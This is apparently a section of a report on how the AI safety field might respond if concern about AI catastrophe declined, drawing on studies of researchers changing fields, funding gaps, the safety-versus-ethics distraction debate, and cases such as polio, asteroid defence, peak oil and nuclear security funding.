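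Still, most of the affected scientists seem to have stayed close to their old subject. Entering a new broad field raises pivot size by about 0.2, so an average rise of 0.025 could mean that one researcher in eight changed fields and the rest carried on as before, or that everyone moved an eighth of that distance.

It is less clear how much of the lost impact came from moving. Dividing the fall in hits by the rise in pivot size gives a penalty of about 16 percentage points for going from a pivot size of 0 to 1, which is three times the gap between the smallest and largest pivots in the full set of papers. This calculation assumes that a retraction harms later papers only by making scientists change subject, which seems doubtful. In the psychology data, it gives a penalty of more than 100 points, which is impossible, though the estimate is very imprecise. Forced moves may reduce impact more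 than chosen ones, but a more likely explanation for the large penalties is that scientists who stay in a discredited area also lose readers. If AI safety fell out of favour, the work of those who remained might lose impact too.

Retractions are an imperfect analogy for a loss of concern about AI risk. A retraction suggests that a finding is false, whereas a discovery about how language models work would still be true if the risk from AI turned out to be small, and AI companies might keep using it. But a broad loss of concern about AI could threaten the funding of the whole field, which a retraction rarely does.

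### The pull of COVID-19

The pandemic drew scientists towards a new subject instead of driving them from an old one. In 2020 they published about 95,500 papers on COVID-19, with a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year.

These figures can't be compared directly with the changes after retractions, because they cover only the scientists who took up the new subject, while the retraction averages also include everyone who didn't change subject. They do show that thousands of scientists will move far from their previous research when a problem is urgent, though some had little choice. Several of the 21 biomedical researchers Coburn interviewed for *Why researchers change direction* mentioned institutions that had redeployed malaria researchers to COVID-19.

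Larger pivots still tended to do worse. The 2020 papers had had little time to gather citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals publish hits. Larger pivots went with lower impact in about 90% of fields among papers on other subjects, but in only about 60% among COVID-19 papers, so the drop in impact may have been smaller in some fields for scientists who moved to the new subject. The COVID-19 teams had about 1.5 more people than usual and included more new collaborators. Such teams did better on average, but their papers also had less impact when the work was further from the authors' past research.

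Few of the papers with large pivots acknowledged a grant, and COVID-19 papers were less likely than other papers to acknowledge one, whatever the size of the pivot. That makes sense if most grants tie researchers to an agreed project. Coburn's interviewees often said they could change direction because a funder had given them protected time or flexible money. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only go to a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

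A fall in concern about AI would resemble a retraction more than a pandemic, because it would give researchers a reason to leave but no obvious place to go. If another emergency arose at the same time, many more might move, and it would be hard to tell how many did so because concern had fallen.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

Funders can also try to steer researchers with money. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, describes a study of targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency would set aside $2m to $3m for projects on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Scientists could apply for these grants or seek money for their own ideas instead.

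Their decisions show how they weigh money against staying close to their earlier work. Simplified, the model in Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), is

chance of applying = α + σ · similarity + φ · money + δ · expected rivals

Here similarity means how close the topic is to the scientist's previous publications. If a topic is less similar by ΔS, the funder has to add σ · ΔS / φ dollars to keep the scientist equally likely to apply. The term for rivals accounts for the extra competitors that large sums attract. Without it, scientists would appear to care less about money than they do.

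Myers estimated that scientists would need to expect roughly $4m to be willing to change their subject by 30%, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. A 10% increase in funding changes the similarity between their old and new work by only about 1%. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1% of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

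Even the changes that Myers treats as substantial can look small to an outsider. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, he imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and a more typical one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. By his estimate, the scientist would want four times as much grant money to choose the typical project over the close one. Moving from research on language models to research on malaria would be a far larger change than any in his data.

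Myers attributes the high price of changing direction to equipment, expertise and taste. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, a specialist's knowledge may be of little use in other fields, and scientists have preferences about what they study.

The grant also pays for research, so the $4m is not simply a loss. In the published version of the study, Myers (2020) reports that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could be worth more than the added cost. The figure also comes from scientists who could have continued their old work. If AI safety grants were no longer available, their recipients would be choosing between a new subject and no grant, and much less than $4m might persuade them to switch.

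Myers also compared winners with scientists whose equally good proposals went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. In his 2023 slides, however, Myers answers "yes" to whether these changes of direction persist. Both could be true if the new direction lasts for several years without becoming permanent. Four to five years is also the usual length of an NIH research grant, so researchers may return to their old interests when the grant ends. A donor who wanted to turn AI safety researchers into biosecurity researchers would probably have to pay for more than one grant.

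Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Coburn concluded that funders who want to change research directions need to do more than offer money for a topic. AI safety's main funder has some experience helping people change direction, because it has paid for career transitions, including after FTX collapsed.

### People who leave when grants lapse

Some researchers would leave research altogether if their funding stopped. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues matched NIH grants with US tax and employment records to see what happens to laboratory staff when money arrives late. They studied only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, and more than 20% of these had a gap of over 30 days between grant periods.

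Laboratories with a single main grant had little other funding to draw on. In an earlier study, Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying less to employees.

Among about 4,200 people in single-grant laboratories, a gap raised the chance of having no US job by 3 percentage points. Without the gap, the share with no US job would still have risen by about 8 points over the next five years as people finished their posts and moved on, so the gap added more than a third to the increase. The effect was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Tham and colleagues found no effect for faculty, whom universities often employ on long contracts, or for people in laboratories with several grants.

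About half of the people the gaps pushed out of US employment seem to have left the country. Close to nine in ten of those pushed out published less than before, so they did not simply continue their research elsewhere. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers, it seems partly because they had to leave in a hurry and took jobs that suited them badly.

All of these laboratories eventually got their money, but many of the people they had lost did not come back. The rise in people without a US job lasted at least five years, and funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. AI safety could therefore permanently lose some of its junior staff after a brief dip in concern, even if donors soon changed their minds again.

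An AI safety organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving alone is in much the same position as a laboratory with one grant. Multi-year grants offer some protection, like long contracts did for faculty.

### How much carries over to AI safety

Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine or from science as a whole, and AI safety differs from both. Its technical researchers need computing power and access to models, but they can usually rent these, so they have no expensive laboratory to abandon. Many are also early in their careers, after the influx of junior people that Todd described.

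Being early in a career doesn't seem to help researchers much when they change direction. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty for large pivots was at least as large for researchers in their first three years of publishing as for those with ten or more years' experience. But those researchers were already publishing in the new subject, and people who retrain first may do better.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined people who change subject early in their careers, using 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university. More than a third of the applicants wanted to enter a different subject from their last degree. The average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Lowering an applicant's undergraduate grade average by 0.06 on a four-point scale would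 have had the same effect. A recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of this penalty, although the result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

Students who changed subject and were admitted took longer to finish. At any given time, they were about 11% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their subject. But they published about as much and were cited about as often. The admissions committee, however, had already turned away the applicants it thought least suited to the change. Even so, a young AI safety researcher willing to spend several years on a new degree would probably catch up.

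Few would need to go that far to find a job. The laboratory staff in Tham and colleagues' study earned less after an interruption, but a machine learning engineer who leaves a safety nonprofit for industry may well earn more. Someone who studies how to control AI agents could take a job making those agents more reliable and still use nearly everything they know. So leaving AI safety can be easy even when moving to another cause is hard, and if concern fell, more technical people could go to AI companies than to biology laboratories.

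How hard it is to change cause also depends on the job. An interpretability researcher who moved to nuclear policy would lack the contacts and the knowledge of treaties and weapons that employers want. A move to AI-enabled biological threats would be easier, because an expert on language models could test what the models reveal about pathogens while biologists supplied the other expertise. Accountants, recruiters and event organisers could work for a malaria charity with little retraining. Policy staff fall in between, since they know how legislation works but would have to learn a new subject and meet new officials.

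Scientists who move into a new field sometimes do very well. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay and colleagues, found that after a star scientist died, newcomers entered the field and produced an unusually large share of highly cited work. Many came from neighbouring fields, and the star's prestige had discouraged them from entering. People leaving AI safety might also do best in a nearby subject that has room for new ideas.

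Because of these costs, researchers should respond less than donors to a small change in the risk estimate. A researcher might think that a year of work by a trained person does as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. If changing field would make this researcher 40% less productive, in line with Hill and colleagues' estimate for hits, the value of AI safety work has to fall by more than 40% before moving makes sense. A fall in the risk estimate from 25% to 20%, like that in the worried forecasters' median in 2023, would be too small. A fall from 15% to 7%, the smaller of the drops for which the FTX Future Fund offered a prize, would be enough. A donor would start to move money after either fall.

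That threshold depends on how long the penalty lasts, which Hill and colleagues did not measure. If the penalty disappeared after three years and the researcher stayed in biosecurity for ten, the average loss would be only 12%, and even the forecasters' change of mind would justify a move. Hill's and Tham's studies also use data from 2020 or earlier, so they can't measure how much today's AI models help people learn a new field.

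## Whether concern about AI catastrophe takes effort from other problems

Some critics of AI safety think concern about catastrophe takes money, legislation and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. If they are right, a fall in concern could return some of that effort to work on those harms, but it need not do so if the concern never took any effort from that work.

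### The distraction claim

The claim that concern about AI catastrophe takes effort from other problems became prominent in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema that July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues replied that such a priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from present harms.

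Richards and colleagues reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funding has to go to the problems that society ranks highest. Attention is limited too, and people copy each other in deciding what deserves it, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. They compared rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity, but which society spends little on preventing because it is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems.

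They also worried about rules that suit one problem but worsen others. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to stop a system from escaping human control, but it could make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

Richards and colleagues objected to ranking research on extinction risk among the world's top priorities. They thought this would also draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They did not want the research to stop, and they expected some of it to have immediate benefits.

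Other critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate the policy debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this version into steps and finds little support for its causal links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2bn, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, but this doesn't affect whether the objection is sound.

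### When worries compete

The blogger Scott Alexander had questioned the logic of the distraction claim two years before the Noema essay. He was responding to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had urged people to recognise the costs AI already imposes and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", a line Alexander quoted in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*

In a follow-up, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), Alexander pointed out that nobody tells people to stop worrying about police brutality so that they can worry about police who fake evidence. These concerns are complements, because people who hear about one kind of abuse become more willing to believe in the other. He also noted that nobody complains that worry about obstruction in Congress takes away from worry about COVID-19 in poor countries.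 Those subjects are too far apart to affect each other much.

The distraction claim is true only if present and future AI risks are substitutes, so that more concern about one reduces concern about the other. Alexander could hardly think of another pair of worries that people treat this way, except when political opponents try to score points.

His police example overlooks the division among people concerned about AI. The people who complain about police brutality are mostly the same people who complain about faked evidence, but many researchers who study AI bias think the extinction scenario is nonsense and distrust those who promote it. If a minister takes advice from one camp, the other may lose influence, even though a government could easily act on both problems.

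Alexander accepted that money works differently from attention. A charity with a fixed budget for disability has to choose between researching cures and supporting disabled people now. But a grant takes money only from whatever the same donor would otherwise have funded. Alexander expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund stopped supporting work on long-term AI risk, it would instead support work on nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks. He saw no reason for it to choose algorithmic bias.

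### An experimental test

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

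One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

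The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
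| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines did raise AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

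*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms too. That is too strong, because only the February increase remains significant after the correction. It is safer to conclude that the headlines had little effect on concern about immediate harms in either direction.

Participants could also give every harm a ten, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose among them. Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. And Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of raising concern about extinction, while this report is about lowering it. If the effect is the same in reverse, people who stopped fearing extinction would worry about bias and job losses about as much as before.

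The public may have had little concern about extinction to redirect, at least before the alarm of 2026. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rose more when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### After the surge of 2023

Concern about extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development. That December, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) examined whether AI's present harms had received less attention as a result. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

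President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit that November better fits the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

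**Public attention.** Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the surge, and several well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were close to zero. Grunewald considered this weak evidence, because other events could have influenced several kinds of search at once.

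The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57m over five years in 2021 and $1.33m over three years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200m for work on present harms. These grants show that funding for this work did not collapse immediately, but foundations may have started considering some of them before the surge in concern about AI catastrophe, and a slower shift would not yet have been visible.

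Grunewald's evidence covers less than a year, and President Trump has since repealed the executive order. But at least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has watched events for longer and, in a statement quoted in the LessWrong commentary, admits he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks neither the version about individual opinion nor the one about the coalitions that lobby governments has proved true. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

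The commentary argues that Republicans came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias, which made them less willing to hear about extinction. If so, the two concerns do conflict, but the campaigns about bias hurt efforts to prevent catastrophe, rather than the reverse.

### Safety and ethics papers

In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) revived the distraction claim with much more data. It argued that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and shifted political attention away from harms to the public, especially harms to Black people. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. "Ethics" covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while "safety" covered the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable AI.

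| Accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6% of all papers) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (5.3% of ethics papers) | 69 (5.7%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the amount of ethics work did not shrink. Race-focused papers quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so the race-focused share of all papers rose slightly, from 0.24% to 0.34%. Race-focused papers made up 5% to 7% of ethics papers every year.

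These counts can't show whether safety research displaced anything, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety boom. Silva and Oduro found 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, 69 of them about race. The boom could have halved both numbers, for example from 2,426 and 138, by attracting people who would otherwise have studied ethics. It could also have raised them, for example from 800 and 46, by making more people interested in every kind of harm from AI. Race-focused papers make up about 5.7% of ethics papers in all these cases, so their steady share is no evidence either way.

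The same uncertainty applies to AI companies' safety frameworks, which specify the dangers that oblige a company to act. Silva and Oduro note that most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and don't require action on racial discrimination. Without the fear of catastrophe, companies might have written frameworks about discrimination or no frameworks at all.

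The figures are evidence against the idea that growth in safety research automatically helps related subjects. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 mention race, and it is not a central topic in any of them. The number is low partly because the study usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety.

Much of the safety research might also continue if concern fell. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Almost three quarters were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Fear of catastrophe motivates some of this work, but companies also want it for ordinary products.

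### Attention, budgets and working hours

Public attention to AI can grow at the expense of unrelated subjects. A newspaper can print more about both the risk of extinction from AI and biased hiring software by printing less about sport. If the fear of extinction faded, the newspaper might print less about AI altogether, and campaigners against bias could lose some of the audience that the fear had brought them.

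A funder with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on two problems, even if every survey finds that people can worry about both at once. A fall in concern about AI catastrophe would therefore free some money, even if the earlier rise had taken nothing from AI ethics.

Money freed from AI safety would probably not go to AI ethics. Ford and MacArthur, two of the main foundations behind AI ethics groups, aren't among the largest funders of AI safety. The other causes that Coefficient Giving already funds, such as global health, are the most likely to have lost money to AI safety and to gain if concern fell. The evidence about safety and ethics is largely irrelevant to those causes.

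Governments fall in between. Parliamentary time is limited, but one law or executive order can deal with several harms, as Biden's order did. A requirement to test AI models before release could cover both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, although the officials checking the results would still have to divide their time between the two.

Researchers have limited working hours. Someone who spends 30 hours a week on AI control can't spend those hours on biased medical software, and the groups that switched to AI from other causes had to take time from other work. If these researchers lost interest in catastrophe, some of them could move to AI's present harms more easily than to malaria. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had done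 work that touched on both AI safety and AI ethics. This measure is generous, because a single paper containing keywords from both fields was enough.

Most safety researchers who moved to ethics would need new colleagues. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that the links between the two fields depended heavily on a few well-connected people. Removing the 100 best-connected authors from the network raised this share to about 86%, and removing 300 raised it to over 90%. If those few people left research when concern fell, the others would find it harder to move from safety to ethics.

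## What other fields did when their central danger receded

Concern about AI has never fallen far for long, but in other fields the central danger has receded or seemed to. The main American polio charity was the country's leading health charity when a vaccine beat polio. Astronomers who feared giant asteroids found most of them and learned that none was about to hit the Earth. Bloggers who expected the world to run short of oil saw American production rise sharply. A field can also lose funding for reasons other than lower concern. In nuclear arms control, a major foundation ended its grants even though it thought the danger was growing.

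### Polio: an old charity finds a new cause

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (an old name for polio), now the March of Dimes, in 1938. It collected small gifts from millions of people, and by 1954 it received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*. Tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were all bigger threats to public health, so the charity probably raised this money more through good campaigning than because donors had compared diseases.

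In 1954 the charity ran a trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine with 1.83 million schoolchildren. Researchers announced on 12 April 1955 that the vaccine worked. American cases fell by 86%, from an average of 38,700 a year in the early 1950s to 5,500 in 1957, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Basil O’Connor*, a tribute to the charity's president. TIME reported that there were fewer than 1,000 cases a year by 1962.

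The charity had to close or find another purpose. On the day of the announcement, O'Connor told reporters that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the charity might turn to it. Donations for polio then shrank, and local branches ran short of money. In July 1958 he announced that the charity would take on birth defects instead.

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, the March of Dimes first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after narrowing its mission to birth defects. By 1998 its income was $181.3m, according to the encyclopedia entry *March of Dimes*.

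Some of the March of Dimes' experience with polio still applied. Virginia Apgar, a doctor who worked for the charity from 1959 until her death in 1974, campaigned for vaccination against rubella, which can cause birth defects if a woman catches it during pregnancy. The charity also credits her with starting its interest in premature birth, which later became one of its main subjects.

Polio was still common in other countries, and Rotary International began fighting it there in 1979. The March of Dimes stayed with children's health in the United States, where its donors and volunteers lived. A charity that cared only about reducing polio might have moved its work abroad instead.

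Less is known about what the volunteers did next. The sociologist David Sills studied them in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. He asked what happens to volunteers' energy when their job is done, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. But the book came out a year before the charity chose birth defects, so Sills could not have observed how many volunteers accepted the new cause.

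### Asteroids: less danger, more money

In the 1990s Congress asked NASA to find nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, because an impact by one of them could cause a global catastrophe. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimated the danger at more than 1,000 deaths a year before the search, and 91 a year once astronomers had found about 85% of these asteroids. Both figures are averages over very long periods, because impacts that kill enormous numbers of people are very rare and in almost every year nobody dies.

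A simplified version of the calculation is

expected deaths a year = undiscovered asteroids × chance that each one hits in a year × deaths per impact

There are about 940 asteroids of this size, and each has a roughly 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. If an impact killed 700 million people, about a tenth of humanity at the time, the expected toll would be about 1,050 deaths a year. Astronomers then tracked 85% of the asteroids and established that none of those was likely to hit within a century. The remaining 140 or so give an expected toll of about 160 deaths a year. The council's estimate of 91 comes from a fuller model that treats each size of asteroid separately.

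The search for asteroids lowered the estimated risk of an impact without changing the asteroids' paths. The council compares the search to looking both ways before crossing a street. Reassuring tests of AI systems would likewise lower the estimated risk without changing the systems.

NASA greatly increased its spending on the search at this point rather than cutting it, as Dreier (2019) documents in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

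| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7m |
| 2012 | $20.4m |
| 2014 | $40.5m |
| 2017 | $60m |
| 2019 | $157m |

In the 2000s NASA spent about $4m a year on the danger from asteroids, which was initially estimated to cause an average of more than 1,000 deaths a year. By 2019 that estimate had fallen to fewer than 100, but NASA was spending $157m a year. Spending per expected death had risen from under $4,000 to over $1.5m.

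Part of the explanation is that in 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, a new target set because even these could devastate a region. But Congress provided no money for this, and the budget stayed below $4m for most of the next five years, so the law doesn't explain why the money arrived when it did.

Dreier, of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, attributes the timing largely to politics. The National Research Council's report made the scientific case for more money in 2010. That year, the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. The budget doubled again in 2014, when NASA planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit.

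The largest increase paid for DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change the asteroid's orbit. DART took $98m of the $157m in 2019. Congress began funding it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects Congress did so because a laboratory in Maryland managed the mission and had no other planetary spacecraft to build.

In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. It probably had less influence on the 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled on that increase, according to Dreier.

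The extra spending may still have been worthwhile. Suppose a $1bn programme found dangerous asteroids early enough to deflect them, halving the remaining toll of 91 deaths a year for a century. It would save about 4,500 lives at roughly $220,000 each. That is cheap by US government standards, but bed nets save lives for far less. When GiveWell (2013) looked briefly at asteroids, it noted that the searches had already eliminated much of the estimated risk and that NASA and Congress were still interested in the rest.

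The astronomers hardly had to change their work, because the methods that find large asteroids also find smaller ones. In 2013, NASA reactivated a retired space telescope, which then discovered 215 more near-Earth objects. The share of 140-metre asteroids astronomers had found rose from 24% in 2014 to 45% in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

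Funding did not always depend on results. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) criticised a five-year grant of $6.5m to a search programme whose ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply. It also found that one executive was managing NASA's near-Earth object programme. In May 2025, after the budget had grown several times over, the office in charge still had only one full-time civil servant.

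NASA's asteroid budget may soon fall for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous asteroids seem, and the drop could easily be mistaken for a loss of concern. NASA is building a $1.6bn space telescope, NEO Surveyor, for launch by June 2028, and has no further search or deflection mission planned, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. NASA expects funding to drop sharply after fiscal 2027, as construction ends. The White House has also proposed cutting NASA's whole budget by 23%, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*.

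### Peak oil: a community that drifted apart

Peak oil is the idea that world oil production will reach a maximum and then decline. Many believers expected this to happen soon and do great economic damage. Their best-known meeting place was The Oil Drum, a blog that two academics, Kyle Saunders and Dave Summers, founded in 2005. Readers posted more than 960,000 comments in eight years, according to *The Last Post* (Big Gav, 2013). The blog's readership grew quickly because oil prices kept spiking, a former contributor wrote in Investing Daily's *A Fond Farewell to The Oil Drum*.

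Then American companies learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale. Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come* calculated that, without shale oil and Canada's oil sands, the world would have produced less crude oil in 2012 than in 2005. Believers in peak oil had been roughly right about the older sources, but new ones had made up the difference. In 2013 they could still argue that the peak was merely late, because no event like the vaccine announcement had shown them that the danger was over.

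The Oil Drum stopped publishing in the summer of 2013. Rembrandt (2013), in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum*, announced the decision for the site's board and blamed a "dwindling number of contributors" and the high cost of running the site. Some commentators concluded that shale had discredited the idea of peak oil. Summers disagreed in *To Forbes* (2013) and attributed the closure to a management decision.

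*A Farewell To The Oil Drum* (Peak Energy, 2013), written by a former co-editor, also rejects the shale explanation. Contributors had been drifting away for years, and every early peak-oil blog the co-editor remembered had already stopped, for the same reasons or because its author was ill. Another editor, who wrote *What The Oil Drum meant* (Resilience, 2013), joined in 2005 and left in early 2008, when oil was expensive and the shale boom had barely begun.

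These departures suggest that tiredness and other commitments explain much of the decline. But shale could explain why so few new writers replaced the old ones. By July 2013, peak-oil discussion was flagging "all over the internet", according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why "Peak Oil" Peaked*. The Oil Drum may have closed because its veterans were worn out just as the subject stopped attracting newcomers.

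The site needed experienced editors and writers, and money was probably not its main problem. Under the closing notice, readers offered to donate, and one offered to host the site on his own servers. Another reader noticed that the staff deflected these offers, and guessed that a small group was tired after eight years. AI safety now similarly has more trouble finding skilled people than money.

Few of the contributors seem to have moved far from the subject. Some planned to continue on their own energy blogs, and a reader set up a replacement forum. One reader, an engineer, had used what he learned from the site to get a job in the oil and gas industry without a pay cut. Another had moved to a community that used no fossil fuels, where he campaigned about peak oil and climate change. These are only two stories from people who cared enough to comment, but the engineer's resembles the likely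 path of a safety researcher who joins an AI company.

### Nuclear weapons: a funder leaves while the danger grows

The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and nearly 16,000 in 2015. Public interest in nuclear weapons faded after the Cold War, but the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on them, kept funding the field. Its grants supported work that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Soviet collapse made a deliberate nuclear war less likely, but it also gave arms-control experts the new problem of securing those weapons.

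The MacArthur Foundation gave $460m to nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2015 it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. Here the goal was for countries to stop making the uranium and plutonium that weapons need and to eliminate their stockpiles. The foundation had spent about $100m on this by 2020.

The foundation then commissioned an evaluation of the programme, ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), which covered 228 grants to 88 organisations. The evaluators found that grantees had contributed to some useful decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But they found no sign that the system of treaties and agreements was becoming stable enough for the larger goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. They partly blamed the first Trump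 administration, which doubted the value of such agreements.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave nuclear security after a final $30m. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear programme, attributed the decision to this review. The foundation had also recently appointed a new president, who was reviewing all its grants, and its lead nuclear officer had left around the same time.

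None of these reasons is that the danger had fallen. According to the foundation's own account, the risk of nuclear use rose in the 2010s. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, by two of its officers, Kalionzes and Schlater, describes Russia's 2022 threats to use nuclear weapons. The foundation made its last nuclear grants that same year.

The foundation had lowered its estimate of how tractable the problem was, not its estimate of the risk, like a pessimist about AI who gives up on prevention. The choice of goal also mattered. A programme that aims to eliminate the world's weapons material will very likely look like a failure after five years, even if it does some good. An AI funder who promised to solve alignment by 2030 could end up in the same position.

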